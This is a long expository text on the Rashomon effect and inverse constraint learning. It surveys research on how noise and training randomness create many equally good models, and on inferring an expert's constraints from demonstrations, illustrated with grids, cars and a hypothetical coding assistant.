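If B is the largest number of good models that are all more than 2δ apart, then by the theorem the Rashomon set contains at least B simple models. If the loss is also bounded and the simple class is not too flexible for the sample size, these simple models will probably perform about as well on new data as on the training data.

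Without the first assumption, all the simple models could be in a region with no good models. Without the second, a simple model could closely resemble a good one but have a much higher loss. A model that barely qualifies as good may have a simple neighbour that misses the cutoff, so strictly the argument needs good models whose loss is at least Kδ below the cutoff.

These assumptions largely account for the existence of a simple good model. Let the distance between two yes-or-no models be the share of cases on which they differ. Models that differ on 1% of cases differ in accuracy by at most one percentage point. If every good model has a simple neighbour that differs from it on at most 1% of cases, then so does the best model, and that neighbour is within one point of the best accuracy. A simple good model therefore exists at any tolerance of one percentage point or more, however small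 the Rashomon ratio. A larger Rashomon set contains more simple good models, which makes it easier to find one.

Semenova, Rudin and Parr ran five standard algorithms, ranging from logistic regression to large collections of decision trees, on the 38 data sets. Wherever the Rashomon ratio was relatively large, the five training accuracies were within about five percentage points of one another. But the algorithms also performed alike on some data sets with tiny ratios. Similar results from different algorithms are therefore easy to check for but an unreliable sign of a large Rashomon set.

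A simple model can be accurate without being the true one. The theorem is about loss, and a simple approximation of a complicated process can have low loss. The 2019 version states that the goal in machine learning is "not necessarily to find out the truth" but to predict well on new data.

Rudin and colleagues illustrate this by predicting loan defaults with data from the credit-scoring company FICO. A decision tree with seven leaves is about 72% accurate, and so is a model that adds up separate scores for 11 features. The tree relies on combinations of features, which the additive model does not use. At most one can correctly describe how defaults arise, and quite possibly neither does.

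### How noise enlarges the set

Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, explain why simple models so often do well on data about people. Their argument has four steps:

1. Noise increases the variance of the loss. If a model is wrong on 10% of cases and someone flips a random 20% of the labels, its error rate rises to 26%. The variance of its loss, p(1 − p) for an error rate p, rises from 0.09 to 0.19.
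2. Higher variance makes training results a less reliable guide to new data. The paper proves an upper limit on the gap between the two that increases with the variance.
3. The analyst notices the gap during validation and switches to a simpler class of models. When the researchers added noise to four data sets, validation favored shallower decision trees.
4. The simpler class has a higher Rashomon ratio. The paper proves this for trees under assumptions about their leaves and features, and finds the same pattern for trees or linear models on 19 data sets.

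The second step depends partly on the experiments, because an upper limit can rise without the actual gap rising. In the fourth step, deeper trees include more good models in total, but the number of bad ones grows faster. The four steps therefore explain why a large share of the models in a simple class are good, not why the total number of good models is large.

Noise can also enlarge the Rashomon set when the model class stays the same. If a random share ρ of labels flips, a model with error rate L has an expected error rate of ρ + (1 − 2ρ)L. The expected gap between any two models therefore shrinks to 1 − 2ρ times its original size. With 20% of labels flipped, a five-point gap becomes three points, which brings a model that was outside a three-point tolerance within it.

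Semenova, Rudin and Parr prove that this kind of noise cannot shrink the true Rashomon set, which may stay the same if no model is close enough to the cutoff. Their informal explanation is that every good model's error rate rises by the same amount. This is slightly wrong, because the error rates of more accurate models rise more.

Semenova, Chen and colleagues tested the effect on 12 data sets with decision trees of depth four. They flipped up to 25% of the labels, with 25 random draws at each noise level. The average number of good trees increased with noise. Disagreement among the good trees also increased on most data sets, but not on FICO or Bar, which may already have been very noisy. They acknowledge that the evidence linking noise to larger Rashomon sets is mostly experimental.

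Clean data can have a large Rashomon set too. Semenova, Rudin and Parr consider two groups whose values on one feature follow bell curves of equal width, and a model that separates them with a single cutoff. In their numerical calculations, the range of good cutoffs was narrowest when the groups' averages were about two standard deviations apart. The range is wider when the groups overlap more, because all the cutoffs are similarly poor, and when they are further apart, because any cutoff in the gap works well.

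More overlap between classes can also reduce multiplicity. In *Data as a Lever*, Ganesh, Hsu and Farnadi (2025) compare "neighbouring" data sets, such as those produced by filling in missing values in different ways, and find less multiplicity in the ones with more overlap.

The argument from noise may not apply to a system that always gives the same answer to the same input. Rudin and colleagues note that a complicated function without noise can have an extremely small Rashomon set, and that simple approximations of it generally lose accuracy. So the success of short rules at predicting loan defaults is weak evidence that a short rule describes the coding assistant. A small Rashomon set would at least leave fewer candidates for the real rule, provided the class includes it.

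### Randomness in training

Neural networks have too many possible settings for anyone to list all the good ones, so researchers train the same network repeatedly and compare the results. *Model Agreement via Anchoring* (2026) notes that two models trained on the same data can still disagree if the training process is random.

Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, examined three sources of randomness: the initial weights, the order of the training examples, and dropout, which temporarily switches off random units during training. They varied one source at a time while holding the others fixed, and also varied all three together. Each configuration produced 100 networks. The researchers kept those within a tolerance of the best in the group, using ten tolerances from 0.1% to 3%, and measured three dimensions of multiplicity:

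- *Solution-space multiplicity* is the number of networks that qualify.
- *Predictive multiplicity* is their ambiguity, here the share of test cases on which at least two of them disagree.
- *Decision-basis multiplicity* is the extent to which networks that give the same answer rely on different features. The researchers estimated it by comparing the features that four explanation methods ranked highest.

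The networks had similar average accuracy whichever source varied. These are the averages and standard deviations for one training setting (batches of 32 examples):

| Data set | Initial weights vary | Order varies | Dropout varies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoken letters (ISOLET) | 86.2% ± 1.6 | 86.4% ± 1.2 | 86.3% ± 0.9 |
| Handwritten digits | 95.4% ± 0.6 | 95.8% ± 0.3 | 95.8% ± 0.3 |
| Waveforms | 84.5% ± 1.3 | 83.2% ± 1.2 | 83.2% ± 1.0 |
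| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 86.7% ± 0.3 | 86.6% ± 0.3 | 86.8% ± 0.3 |
| Clothing images (Fashion-MNIST) | 93.0% ± 0.2 | 92.9% ± 0.2 | 92.9% ± 0.2 |

On the first three data sets, varying the initial weights usually produced the fewest good networks but the most disagreement among them. Those networks also had the least overlap in their important features. Varying the order or the dropout produced more good networks, and they agreed more often. The number of good models is therefore a poor guide to how much they disagree.

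Ambiguity reached about 50% on CIFAR-10, despite its 50,000 training images, but was typically below 20% on Fashion-MNIST. Two networks that are each wrong on 14% of images can disagree on at most 28% of them, so the 50% figure must combine disagreements between many pairs of networks.

The study covers only networks that these training procedures happened to reach, which may be a small part of the full Rashomon set. When only the order or the dropout varied, all 100 networks started from the same initial weights, and a different starting point might have given different results. The study also did not vary the amount of training data, but it cites *Can we Agree?* (2023) for evidence that explanations become more stable as training data increases.

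### An advantage for designers and a problem for investigators

Rudin and colleagues see the Rashomon effect mainly as an opportunity. A designer with a complete list of good models can choose one that is simpler or fairer, or that follows expert knowledge, while losing little or no accuracy. A regulator can also check a company's claim that no fairer model in a given class is equally accurate.

Having many good models is a problem for anyone trying to explain the data. Breiman suggested combining them, but *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (2018) points out that many different combinations may also fit equally well. D'Amour similarly regards this multiplicity as a central challenge for anyone who wants more from a model than accurate predictions.

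Both views follow from the fact that the data do not favor any of the equally good models. Bayes' rule makes this precise for two models h₁ and h₂:

P(h₁ | data) / P(h₂ | data) = [P(data | h₁) / P(data | h₂)] × [P(h₁) / P(h₂)]

If the models make the data equally probable, the first ratio on the right is 1. Any remaining preference comes from the second ratio, which represents the analyst's beliefs before seeing the data. Designers can therefore choose a model by their own criteria without contradicting the data, but investigators who do the same gain no new evidence about which rule a system follows.

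The coding assistant's designer could reasonably choose "refuse if B and C" because it blocks the fewest commands. But an investigator cannot conclude on those grounds that the existing assistant follows this rule.

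## What can demonstrations reveal about a constraint?

Demonstrations reveal a constraint only where the expert gives something up to respect it. If observers know what the expert wants and see the expert pass up a better way of getting it, they can infer that something about the better way is forbidden. If a constraint never rules out an option the expert would prefer, the expert behaves the same with or without it. Most methods handle this ambiguity by preferring few or simple constraints.

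### Why the passed-up option matters

*Inverse constraint learning* means inferring a constraint from an expert's demonstrations, usually assuming the reward is known. The reward is a number that measures how well the expert does, such as minus the length of a route. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) contrasts this with inverse reinforcement learning, which infers the reward of an expert who faces no constraint.

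Demonstrations contain only permitted behaviour, so they are always consistent with a constraint that forbids everything the demonstrations do not show. Observers therefore need the reward to identify more specific candidates. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (2025) describes constraints intuitively as forbidding highly rewarding behaviour that the expert chose to avoid.

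Suppose a user asks the coding assistant to free up disk space as quickly as possible, and it spends an hour compressing files that it could have deleted in a second. An observer who knows that only speed counts can infer that something stops the assistant from deleting files.

Whatever keeps the expert from doing something need not be a rule. Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, count both prohibitions and physical limits as constraints. In their example, a car stays below 100 km/h because of the speed limit and accelerates gently because of its engine. The assistant may similarly lack the access rights to delete anything. The demonstrations look the same whether the expert is forbidden to do something or unable to do it.

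### A worked example on a grid

In one example, an agent moves up, down, left or right on a 3-by-3 grid and loses one point per move. The expert starts at middle-left and wants to reach middle-right. The direct route through the centre takes two moves, but the expert takes four moves over the top row.

| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | visited | visited | visited |
| **Middle** | start | not visited | goal |
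| **Bottom** | not visited | not visited | not visited |

The expert never breaks the constraint, so the five visited cells are permitted. Each of the other four may be permitted or forbidden, which leaves 2⁴ = 16 possible sets of forbidden cells.

Taking the reward into account halves this number. The centre is the only cell between start and goal on the direct route, so an expert who always takes a shortest permitted route would have gone through it unless it was forbidden. The route along the bottom row takes four moves, the same as the demonstrated route, so the expert's choice doesn't show whether any cell in that row is forbidden. Any of the row's 2³ = 8 subsets could be forbidden, from no cells to all three.

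Repeated demonstrations add statistical evidence. Suppose the expert picks at random among the shortest permitted routes and takes the top one five times out of five. If only the centre is forbidden, the top and bottom routes are equally short, and the probability of this result is (1/2)⁵ = 1/32. If at least one bottom cell is also forbidden, the top route is the only shortest one, and the probability is 1. Seven of the eight sets therefore tie for the best fit. A preference for the fewest forbidden cells narrows the seven to three, each with the centre and one bottom cell, but those three remain tied.

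More repetitions would hardly help identify which bottom cells are forbidden. Suppose an observer gives each bottom cell an independent 10% chance of being forbidden. After the five trips, the chance that at least one cell is forbidden rises to 92%, but the chance for any particular cell is only 34%. Even an unlimited number of trips would raise the chance for a particular cell only to 37%. These figures also assume that the expert chooses at random. An expert who goes over the top out of habit would make the same five trips even if the whole bottom row were open.

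A different task can be much more informative. Suppose the same expert travels from bottom-left to bottom-right around the top, in six moves. The expert used both bottom corners, so they must be permitted. The two-move route between them passes only through bottom-centre, so that cell must be forbidden. Together, the two demonstrations identify the constraint completely. Kim, Swamy and colleagues, in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, also combine several tasks to learn one constraint. Their example is a kitchen robot that should not break a plate, whether it is making a sandwich or clearing the table.

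### Finding the most likely constraint

Scobee and Sastry turned this kind of reasoning into a general method. They assume a "noisily optimal" expert, who may take any permitted route but is more likely to take a better one. For a route ξ with total reward R(ξ) and a set C of forbidden states and actions:

P(ξ | C) = e^R(ξ) / Z(C) if ξ avoids C, and 0 otherwise

Z(C) is the sum of e^R(ξ) over all routes that avoid C, so the probabilities add up to 1. If N independent demonstrations ξ₁, …, ξ_N all avoid C, their likelihood is:

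P(demonstrations | C) = [e^R(ξ₁) × … × e^R(ξ_N)] / Z(C)ᴺ

Only Z(C) depends on the constraint, so the most likely constraint is the one with the smallest Z(C). This constraint eliminates as much probability as possible without eliminating any demonstrated route.

Scobee and Sastry point out that, without further restrictions, the best answer is always to forbid everything the expert did not do. They avoid this by considering only simple constraints, each of which forbids one state, one action or one feature of the environment. Their program adds these one at a time, always choosing the one that eliminates the most remaining probability. They prove that, after any number of steps, the chosen constraints eliminate at least 63% as much probability as the best set of the same size would.

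A stopping rule limits how many constraints the program adds. It uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the predicted distribution of routes is from the observed one:

D = Σ P_observed(ξ) × ln [P_observed(ξ) / P_predicted(ξ)]

The program stops when the next constraint would reduce D by no more than a chosen threshold, which was 0.1 in the main experiments.

In the 3-by-3 grid, nine routes lead from start to goal without visiting a cell twice. If these are the only routes and every demonstration goes over the top, the program proceeds as follows:

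| Forbidden cells | Predicted probability of the top route | D |
|---|---|---|
| none | 7% | 2.61 |
| centre | 50% | 0.69 |
| centre and one bottom cell | 100% | 0 |

Both additions reduce D by more than 0.1, so the program makes both. Its choice of bottom cell is arbitrary because all three reduce D equally.

D depends on the proportion of demonstrations that take each route, not on the number of demonstrations. A single trip over the top would therefore lead the program to forbid a bottom cell, although half of all trips would go over the top even if the bottom row were open. Scobee and Sastry found such errors in simulations. With fewer than ten demonstrations and a very low threshold, the predictions could match the demonstrations closely while many of the inferred constraints were false.

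The researchers also tested the method on 16 volunteers who walked around an obstacle on the floor. They divided the floor into one-foot squares and took the reward from earlier walks without the obstacle. The method detected an obstacle in the middle but marked only some of its squares, because these were enough to make the others unlikely to be visited. It also marked three squares by mistake. In a simulated 9-by-9 grid, it missed a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left. The goal was to the right of the start, so the agent would almost never have made that move anyway.

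### Proving that a cell is forbidden

A year earlier, Chou, Berenson and Ozay (2018), in *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations*, had published a stricter method, which can separate what the demonstrations prove from what they only suggest. For each demonstration, their program generates cheaper routes that respect all the known limits, such as how the robot can move. If the expert is optimal, every one of these routes must break the unknown constraint somewhere. The program then divides the space into cells and gives each cell the value 1 if it is unsafe and 0 if it is safe, subject to two conditions:

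- The values along a demonstrated route add up to 0.
- The values along each cheaper route add up to at least 1.

Every assignment that meets both conditions is a candidate. To test whether a cell is certainly unsafe, the program sets that cell to 0 and searches for a candidate. If there is none, the cell is unsafe. In the 3-by-3 grid, this test proves that the centre is unsafe and leaves the bottom row undecided.

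The method can allow for an imperfect expert, but its proofs are then weaker. If a demonstration may cost up to 1 + δ times as much as the best permitted route, only routes costing less than the demonstration's cost divided by 1 + δ are certainly unsafe. If the expert in the 3-by-3 grid might take routes twice as long as necessary, a route would need fewer than 4/2 = 2 moves to be certainly unsafe. The direct route takes exactly two, so the centre might be permitted.

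Chou and colleagues counted the candidates in a 5-by-5 grid where the expert could also move diagonally and the forbidden cells formed a U:

| Demonstrations | Candidates, using only the demonstrated routes | Candidates, using cheaper routes as well |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 262,144 | 11,648 |
| 2 | 4,096 | 48 |
| 3 | 1,024 | 12 |
| 4 | 256 | 3 |

The 256 candidates in the last row are the 2⁸ subsets of the eight cells that the expert never visited. The expert avoided more efficient routes, which proves that six of the eight cells are forbidden and that at least one of the other two is. No task can show which, because every more efficient route that enters either of the two cells also enters another cell that could explain why the expert avoided it.

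One of the three remaining candidates forbids all eight unvisited cells. This method can never rule out such a candidate, because forbidding more unvisited cells can never make a demonstrated route worse than its alternatives. Only a visit can therefore prove that a cell is permitted, although a passed-up shortcut can help prove that a cell is forbidden.

Chou and colleagues also prove that the method can only identify the outer layer of a forbidden region. If a system moves at most a distance d in each time step, the method cannot prove that a state more than d inside the region is unsafe. Any route to such a state passes through another unsafe state, which alone would explain why the expert avoided the route. This gap often does not affect predictions, since an expert who cannot enter the outer layer will never reach the interior. It matters if another system can reach the interior without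 landing in that layer, for example by taking longer steps.

### From grids to neural networks

The two earlier methods rely on a finite list of cells, actions or features. Anwar, Malik and colleagues (2021), in *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the list with a neural network that gives each action in each state a score between 0 (forbidden) and 1 (permitted). They illustrate the problem with two bridges, the shorter of which has a lion on it. The simulator contains no lion, so an agent trained there takes the shorter bridge, while the expert takes the longer one. Training alternates between two steps:

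1. Train an agent in the simulator to collect as much reward as it can under the current constraint.
2. Raise the scores of the expert's actions and lower the scores of the agent's actions.

The changes in the second step cancel out where the agent and the expert behave alike. If the agent takes a shortcut that the expert avoids, the scores there fall, and the agent has to find another route in the next round. An extra term in the training objective pushes all scores towards 1, so that the network forbids as little as possible.

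In the main experiment, two simulated robots called HalfCheetah and Ant earned rewards for the distance they covered. Moving backwards was easier, but the constraint ruled out positions more than three units behind the origin. The new method and a rival method adapted from imitation learning both matched the experts' performance. However, the two learned constraints proved very different when the researchers applied them to other robots. Agents that used the rival's constraint performed poorly, apparently because it forbade too much.

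Researchers have since extended these early methods. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) lists versions for environments with random events, incomplete data or several agents. *Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2023) trains an agent to match the expert's average behaviour while keeping its choices as random as possible. Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026), in *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, combine expected reward and safety into one value for each action. The method in *Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) attaches a confidence level to the inferred constraint, and the one in *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2025) requests informative demonstrations.

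Zhang, Chou and Chiu (October 2026) combined the optimality argument with neural networks in *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*. Their program learns from the demonstrations how the system moves, then simulates small variations on the expert's actions. It treats any variation with a higher predicted reward as a violation. The researchers prove that if the expert is optimal and the predictions are correct, such a variation must break the constraint in at least one step. But the program raises the average constraint score over all the variation's steps, so it may also mark permitted states as forbidden.

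A test in four simulated mazes compared methods by dividing the area that the inferred and true constraints share by the total area that either covers. The newer method averaged 0.707, compared with 0.425 for an earlier method that also received examples of possibly unsafe behaviour. Because the test counted the highest-scoring 15% of the maze as forbidden for every method, it measured how well they located the constraint but gave little information about whether they could judge its size.

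Inference is much easier when the form of the constraint is known. In another test, Zhang and colleagues specified in advance that the constraint was a limit on how far back a robot could go, so their program had to estimate only the position of the limit. From one demonstration in HalfCheetah, the program estimated the limit at −2.98, close to the true value of −3. The estimate was less accurate for a version of Ant with the same limit, at −2.05, probably because the demonstration was further from optimal.

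### The set of all costs that explain the expert

*Provably Efficient Exploration in Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Yue, Li and Liu, 2024) describes a set of candidate constraints instead of choosing one. It represents a constraint by a limit on the expected total cost and a *cost function*, which gives each action in each state a cost of zero or more. If the limit is zero, any action with a positive cost is forbidden. A cost function is *feasible* if no other behaviour within the limit would earn more reward than the expert's. The *feasible cost set* contains the feasible cost functions that penalize as few actions as possible.

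To decide whether a cost function belongs to the set, one compares each action with the expert's normal behaviour in the same state. Let A be the extra reward from taking the action once and then continuing as the expert would, and let K be the extra cost of doing so. The cost function must meet three conditions:

- If the expert sometimes takes the action, K = 0.
- If the expert never takes the action and A > 0, then K > 0.
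- If the expert never takes the action and A ≤ 0, then K ≤ 0.

The second condition covers shortcuts the expert passed up. The third keeps the set small by not penalizing actions the expert had no reason to take. Together they do not determine the size of each penalty, but when the limit is zero they determine everything else.

In the 3-by-3 grid, moving from the start to the centre must have a positive cost if the expert would continue from there to the goal. Moving down to the bottom row must have zero cost, because that route has no advantage over the top one. The bottom row is therefore open under the feasible cost set, but the maximum-likelihood method blocks it. Both results come from the same demonstrations, so they differ only because of the assumptions.

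The paper is inconsistent on this point. According to its informal explanation, any different route that earns the same reward as the expert's must break a constraint. That would close the bottom row, which contradicts the third condition. The informal explanation is correct only if the expert uses every equally good route at least occasionally.

Yue and colleagues also study what an agent can learn by exploring. The agent moves around the environment, records where each action leads, and observes what the expert would do in each state it visits. For every cost function c in the true set, the estimated set contains some ĉ that satisfies:

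|c − ĉ| ≤ γ |(P − P̂)V| + |A − Â| ζ

P gives the probabilities of where each action leads, V is the expected future cost, γ is a discount factor that gives later steps less weight, and ζ is a scaling factor. A hat marks an estimate. The first term comes from errors about the environment, and the second also includes errors about the expert's behaviour. Exploration shrinks both terms. Under the paper's guarantee, halving the error takes about four times as many samples.

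Learning more about the environment can even overturn an inference about a constraint. If the agent discovered that mud makes the centre of the 3-by-3 grid slower to cross than the top row, the centre would not be a shortcut, so avoiding it would no longer suggest a constraint.

In tests on four simulated grids, the more efficient of the paper's two exploration strategies needed fewer samples than five alternatives. In two of the grids, the inferred constraint never fully matched the true one because some forbidden cells made no difference to the expert's best behaviour, and exploration cannot correct this mismatch. The preference for few penalties can also exclude the true constraint from the feasible cost set, as it would in the 3-by-3 grid if the bottom row were actually forbidden.

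### Why an unknown reward undermines the inference

All these inferences weaken if the observer is unsure of the reward. In the 3-by-3 grid, a three-point penalty for entering the centre would explain the expert's choice just as well as a ban would, because the expert would then lose five points on the direct route and only four on the top route. The expert could also like the top row and gain a point on first entering each of its cells. The top route would then lose the expert only one point, fewer than any other route, even with no cell forbidden. If the observer cannot rule out such rewards, all 16 sets of forbidden cells are possible again.

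Liu and colleagues explain that researchers usually assume a known reward because different combinations of rewards and constraints can produce the same demonstrations. Chou and colleagues also assume a known reward, because if a constraint is only a penalty, an observer cannot tell whether the expert made a move to avoid the penalty or to do better on the original task.

Penalties can replace constraints in many other problems too. Suppose an expert maximizes a reward r while keeping the expected total of a cost c within a limit ε. The same problem can be written with a multiplier λ ≥ 0, which acts as a price for each unit of cost:

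min over λ of max over π of [ J(π, r − λc) + λε ]

Here π is a way of behaving, and J is its expected total reward when each step earns r − λc. *Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Yue, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites a theorem that the two problems have the same optimal value if rewards and costs are bounded and some behaviour stays strictly below the limit. With the right λ, an expert who obeys the constraint can therefore look like an unconstrained expert who maximizes r − λc. The theorem does not cover outright bans, because they set the limit at zero and no behaviour can stay strictly below that. A large enough penalty may still produce the same behaviour as a ban, as it does in the grid.

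Some methods therefore skip the constraint and learn a correction to the reward. For example, an unsafe route might earn two points and a safe one might earn one. If the expert takes the safe route, any deduction of more than one point for the unsafe route explains the choice. According to Yue and colleagues, this approach needs fewer samples. Their guarantee for learning an explicit constraint requires about 1/(1 − γ)² times as many, or 100 times as many when γ is 0.9. However, an explicit constraint is more reliable when the rewards or the environment change. *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) similarly warns that a reward with built-in penalties may not work under different dynamics or constraints.

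A mistake about the reward can also look like a constraint. In another experiment by Anwar and colleagues, an agent on a rectangular track earned three points each time it drove onto a gold tile. The designers wanted it to drive around the track, but it could earn more by going back and forth on one tile. The expert drove around the track. The method inferred a constraint from the expert's choice of the lower-scoring route, and the resulting agent behaved like the expert. This solved the designers' problem, but it is not evidence that the expert was obeying a ban on going back and forth, because the expert may just have wanted to complete laps.

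The coding assistant that compresses files instead of deleting them presents the same difficulty. It may be following a rule against deletion, or it may have learned to give more weight to preserving the user's data than to speed. In the second case, an urgent enough request could lead it to delete the files.

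## Does a recovered constraint hold when the system or its task changes?

A constraint recovered from demonstrations can carry over to new tasks on the same machine, but it may be wrong for a machine that moves differently. Common methods tend to learn the situations in which the demonstrator could no longer avoid breaking the constraint, and these depend on the demonstrator's speed, brakes and steering. Recovered rewards have a similar weakness. Neural networks that provably behave alike in one setting can also behave very differently when the task becomes slightly longer.

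### Failure and inevitable failure

Suppose a car is heading for a tree on a track too narrow to steer around it. The *failure set* contains the states in which the car has hit the tree. The *inevitable-failure set* also contains the states in which the car can no longer stop in time. Control engineers call this larger set the backward reachable tube.

Derajić (2026), in *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation*, gives a formula for a robot moving straight towards a wall. At speed v and with a maximum deceleration of u, the robot needs a distance of v²/(2u) to stop. For the car, this gives the following stopping distances:

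| Speed | Strong brakes (8 m/s²) | Weak brakes (4 m/s²) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s | 6.25 m | 12.5 m |
| 20 m/s | 25 m | 50 m |
| 30 m/s | 56.25 m | 112.5 m |

The tree is in the same place for both cars, so they have the same failure set, but their different brakes give them different inevitable-failure sets.

In *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube*, Qadri, Swamy and colleagues prove that demonstrations cannot separate the two sets. They compare an expert who must avoid only the failure set with one who must avoid the whole inevitable-failure set:

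- An expert who never fails also never enters the inevitable-failure set, because failure would then follow.
- An expert who avoids the inevitable-failure set also avoids failure, because the larger set includes the smaller one.

The two constraints therefore permit exactly the same behaviour, so for any reward, the best permitted behaviour is the same under both. Giving the expert a new task cannot show which of the two the expert follows, although new tasks can resolve other uncertainties about a constraint. An observer cannot tell whether the driver's rule is "don't hit the tree" or "at 20 m/s, stay at least 25 metres from the tree".

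The proof assumes two conditions that a real driver may not meet. First, if wind or ice can affect the car, the driver plans for the worst case. A less careful driver could pass through the inevitable-failure set without crashing when the wind or ice is mild. Second, the task lasts long enough for the failure to happen. A racing driver who cares only about the finish line might cross it too fast to avoid a tree beyond it.

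### Which constraint the method returns

Qadri and colleagues also prove that, under strong assumptions, a standard method returns the inevitable-failure set. The method works as follows:

1. Train a learner without any constraint to maximize the reward plus a bonus for acting randomly. Because of the bonus, the learner visits every state with some probability.
2. Train a classifier to tell the learner's states from the expert's.
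3. Mark a state as forbidden if its score is infinite.

If ρ(s) is the share of visits that go to state s, the best possible classifier gives that state the score

c(s) = ln [ρ_learner(s) / ρ_expert(s)]

A state that the learner visits twice as often as the expert scores ln 2, or about 0.69. A state that the expert never visits has an infinite score. The expert never enters the inevitable-failure set and, by assumption, visits every state outside it at least occasionally, so the forbidden states are exactly that set.

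The proof assumes perfect training, a classifier that can represent any function, and an expert who acts as randomly as the constraint permits. The last assumption is the least realistic, because real drivers leave many safe states unvisited. Using demonstrations from several tasks can help, since only the combined set needs to cover the safe states. Yang and Sibai warn in *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* that their related method may also learn to forbid safe states that the expert did not visit.

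The tie between the two constraints affects every method that relies on behaviour alone, but the result about the inevitable-failure set applies to methods that classify states in this way. A method that prefers the smallest constraint could instead return the failure set, or part of it.

### A test with two robots

Qadri and colleagues tested their theory on a simulated car-like robot that had to drive around a circular obstacle of radius 1. The robot's normal speed was 0.6, and disturbances could push it at up to 0.6 along each axis. An agile version could adjust its speed by up to 1.5 and turn at a rate of up to 1.5, while a less agile version had limits of 0.7 for both. The agile robot could therefore reverse at 0.9, just fast enough to back away from the obstacle against the strongest possible push, a diagonal one of about 0.85, while the less agile robot could reverse at only 0.1.

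For each version, the researchers trained experts that knew where the obstacle was and collected about 200 demonstrations with various starts and goals. They inferred a constraint from these demonstrations and separately computed the true inevitable-failure set on a grid of eight million states. The true set was larger for the less agile robot, and each learned constraint resembled the true set for that robot. The researchers attribute the remaining errors to gaps in the demonstrations.

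The evidence is mostly visual. A chart shows accuracy scores averaged over three training runs, but according to its caption, the scores measure how closely the learned constraint matches the obstacle itself. That would not test whether the method had learned the inevitable-failure set.

The difference is easy to miss in other experiments because many use very agile robots. If a robot can stop instantly, failure becomes inevitable only when it happens, so the two sets are identical. The maze test by Zhang and colleagues could not reveal the difference either. Their simulated robots had momentum, but the researchers compared the learned and true constraints only at zero velocity, and a robot at rest can avoid a collision by staying still.

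### Too strict or too lax

Suppose the demonstrator's car had weak brakes, so the learned constraint requires 50 metres of clearance at 20 m/s. A second car with strong brakes needs only 25 metres. The constraint is too strict for the second car, which will take unnecessary detours or drive too slowly.

If the demonstrator's car had the strong brakes instead, the effect depends on how the second car uses the constraint. A planning program that takes the weak brakes into account will start braking at 50 metres, because otherwise the car would enter the forbidden region before it could stop. The constraint works in this case. But an alarm that checks only the current state would not sound at 30 metres, when a collision is already inevitable, so the constraint is too lax as a complete list of dangerous states.

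Qadri and colleagues consider only robots that plan ahead. A constraint learned from a moderately agile robot is not too strict for a less agile one, as they claim it is, if the less agile robot has no abilities that the other lacks. The moderately agile robot could follow any safe route open to the less agile one, so its inevitable-failure set cannot contain any state on that route. Their claim does hold when the constraint is transferred to a more agile robot.

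The same problem can occur without physical movement. Suppose the coding assistant never starts a certain clean-up script, because nobody can interrupt it once it starts and it eventually deletes the user's files, which is the actual failure. On a computer where users can interrupt the script before it deletes anything, a ban on starting it would be too strict.

### Benefits on the same machine

The inevitable-failure set can be more useful than the failure set for another task on the same machine. Qadri and colleagues argue that knowing it speeds up the search for a safe policy, because the program doesn't have to discover which states lead to failure. But the inevitable-failure set is hard to compute directly. According to Derajić, standard grid methods are typically practical only for systems with up to five or six state variables, and they require a known failure set.

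Yang and Sibai used constraints learned from demonstrations to train safety filters, which adjust a controller's commands that would be dangerous. In four simulated systems, their filters outperformed two alternatives and did about as well as filters trained with the true safety labels. The systems did not change between training and testing.

To recover the failure set itself, Qadri and colleagues suggest learning a constraint from each of several machines and keeping only the states that all the constraints forbid. They leave this for future work. For the two cars, this method would just return the constraint for the car with stronger brakes. It would be more informative if one car braked better and the other steered better, since each could avoid failure in some situations where the other could not.

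Zhang and colleagues instead simulate variations on the expert's actions and learn separately how the machine moves and what it must avoid. In their theory, a variation that leads to inevitable failure has a value of minus infinity, so only variations that already break the constraint count as evidence. In practice, the program estimates these values from safe demonstrations, which contain no examples of inevitable failure.

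Constraints may also transfer better if they describe events instead of a machine's exact position and speed. *ILCL* (2025) presents a method that learns logical rules about what must happen over time. In new test environments, policies that followed the learned rules had an average violation rate of 7.8%, although the learned rules were worded differently from the true ones.

### Rewards are harder to identify under a known constraint

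Sometimes the observer knows the constraint and wants to learn the reward. In *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that a constraint makes the reward harder to learn when it is *active*, meaning the expert's behaviour is exactly at the constraint's limit.

In their simplest example, the expert repeatedly chooses between two actions with rewards of 0 and 2. The expert is noisily optimal and would choose the better action 88% of the time without a constraint. A constraint limits this to 75%, so the expert chooses the better action exactly 75% of the time.

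An observer who ignored the limit would infer a reward difference of ln(0.75/0.25), or about 1.1, but one who knows about it can conclude only that the difference is at least 1.1. Without the limit, the expert would choose the higher-reward option 75% of the time if the difference were 1.1, and over 99% of the time if it were 5. The demonstrations therefore do not determine what the expert would do without the limit.

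More generally, let r₀ be a reward that explains the expert's behaviour without any constraint. Under suitable assumptions, the rewards that fit the demonstrations are

r(s, a) = r₀(s, a) + η(s) − γ E[η(s′)] + Σᵢ wᵢ cᵢ(s, a), with every wᵢ ≥ 0

Here s′ is the next state, γ is the discount factor and cᵢ is the cost in the i-th active constraint. The terms with η are called *potential shaping*. They can take any values without changing the best behaviour, and they are present even when there is no constraint. The last term adds further uncertainty for each active constraint.

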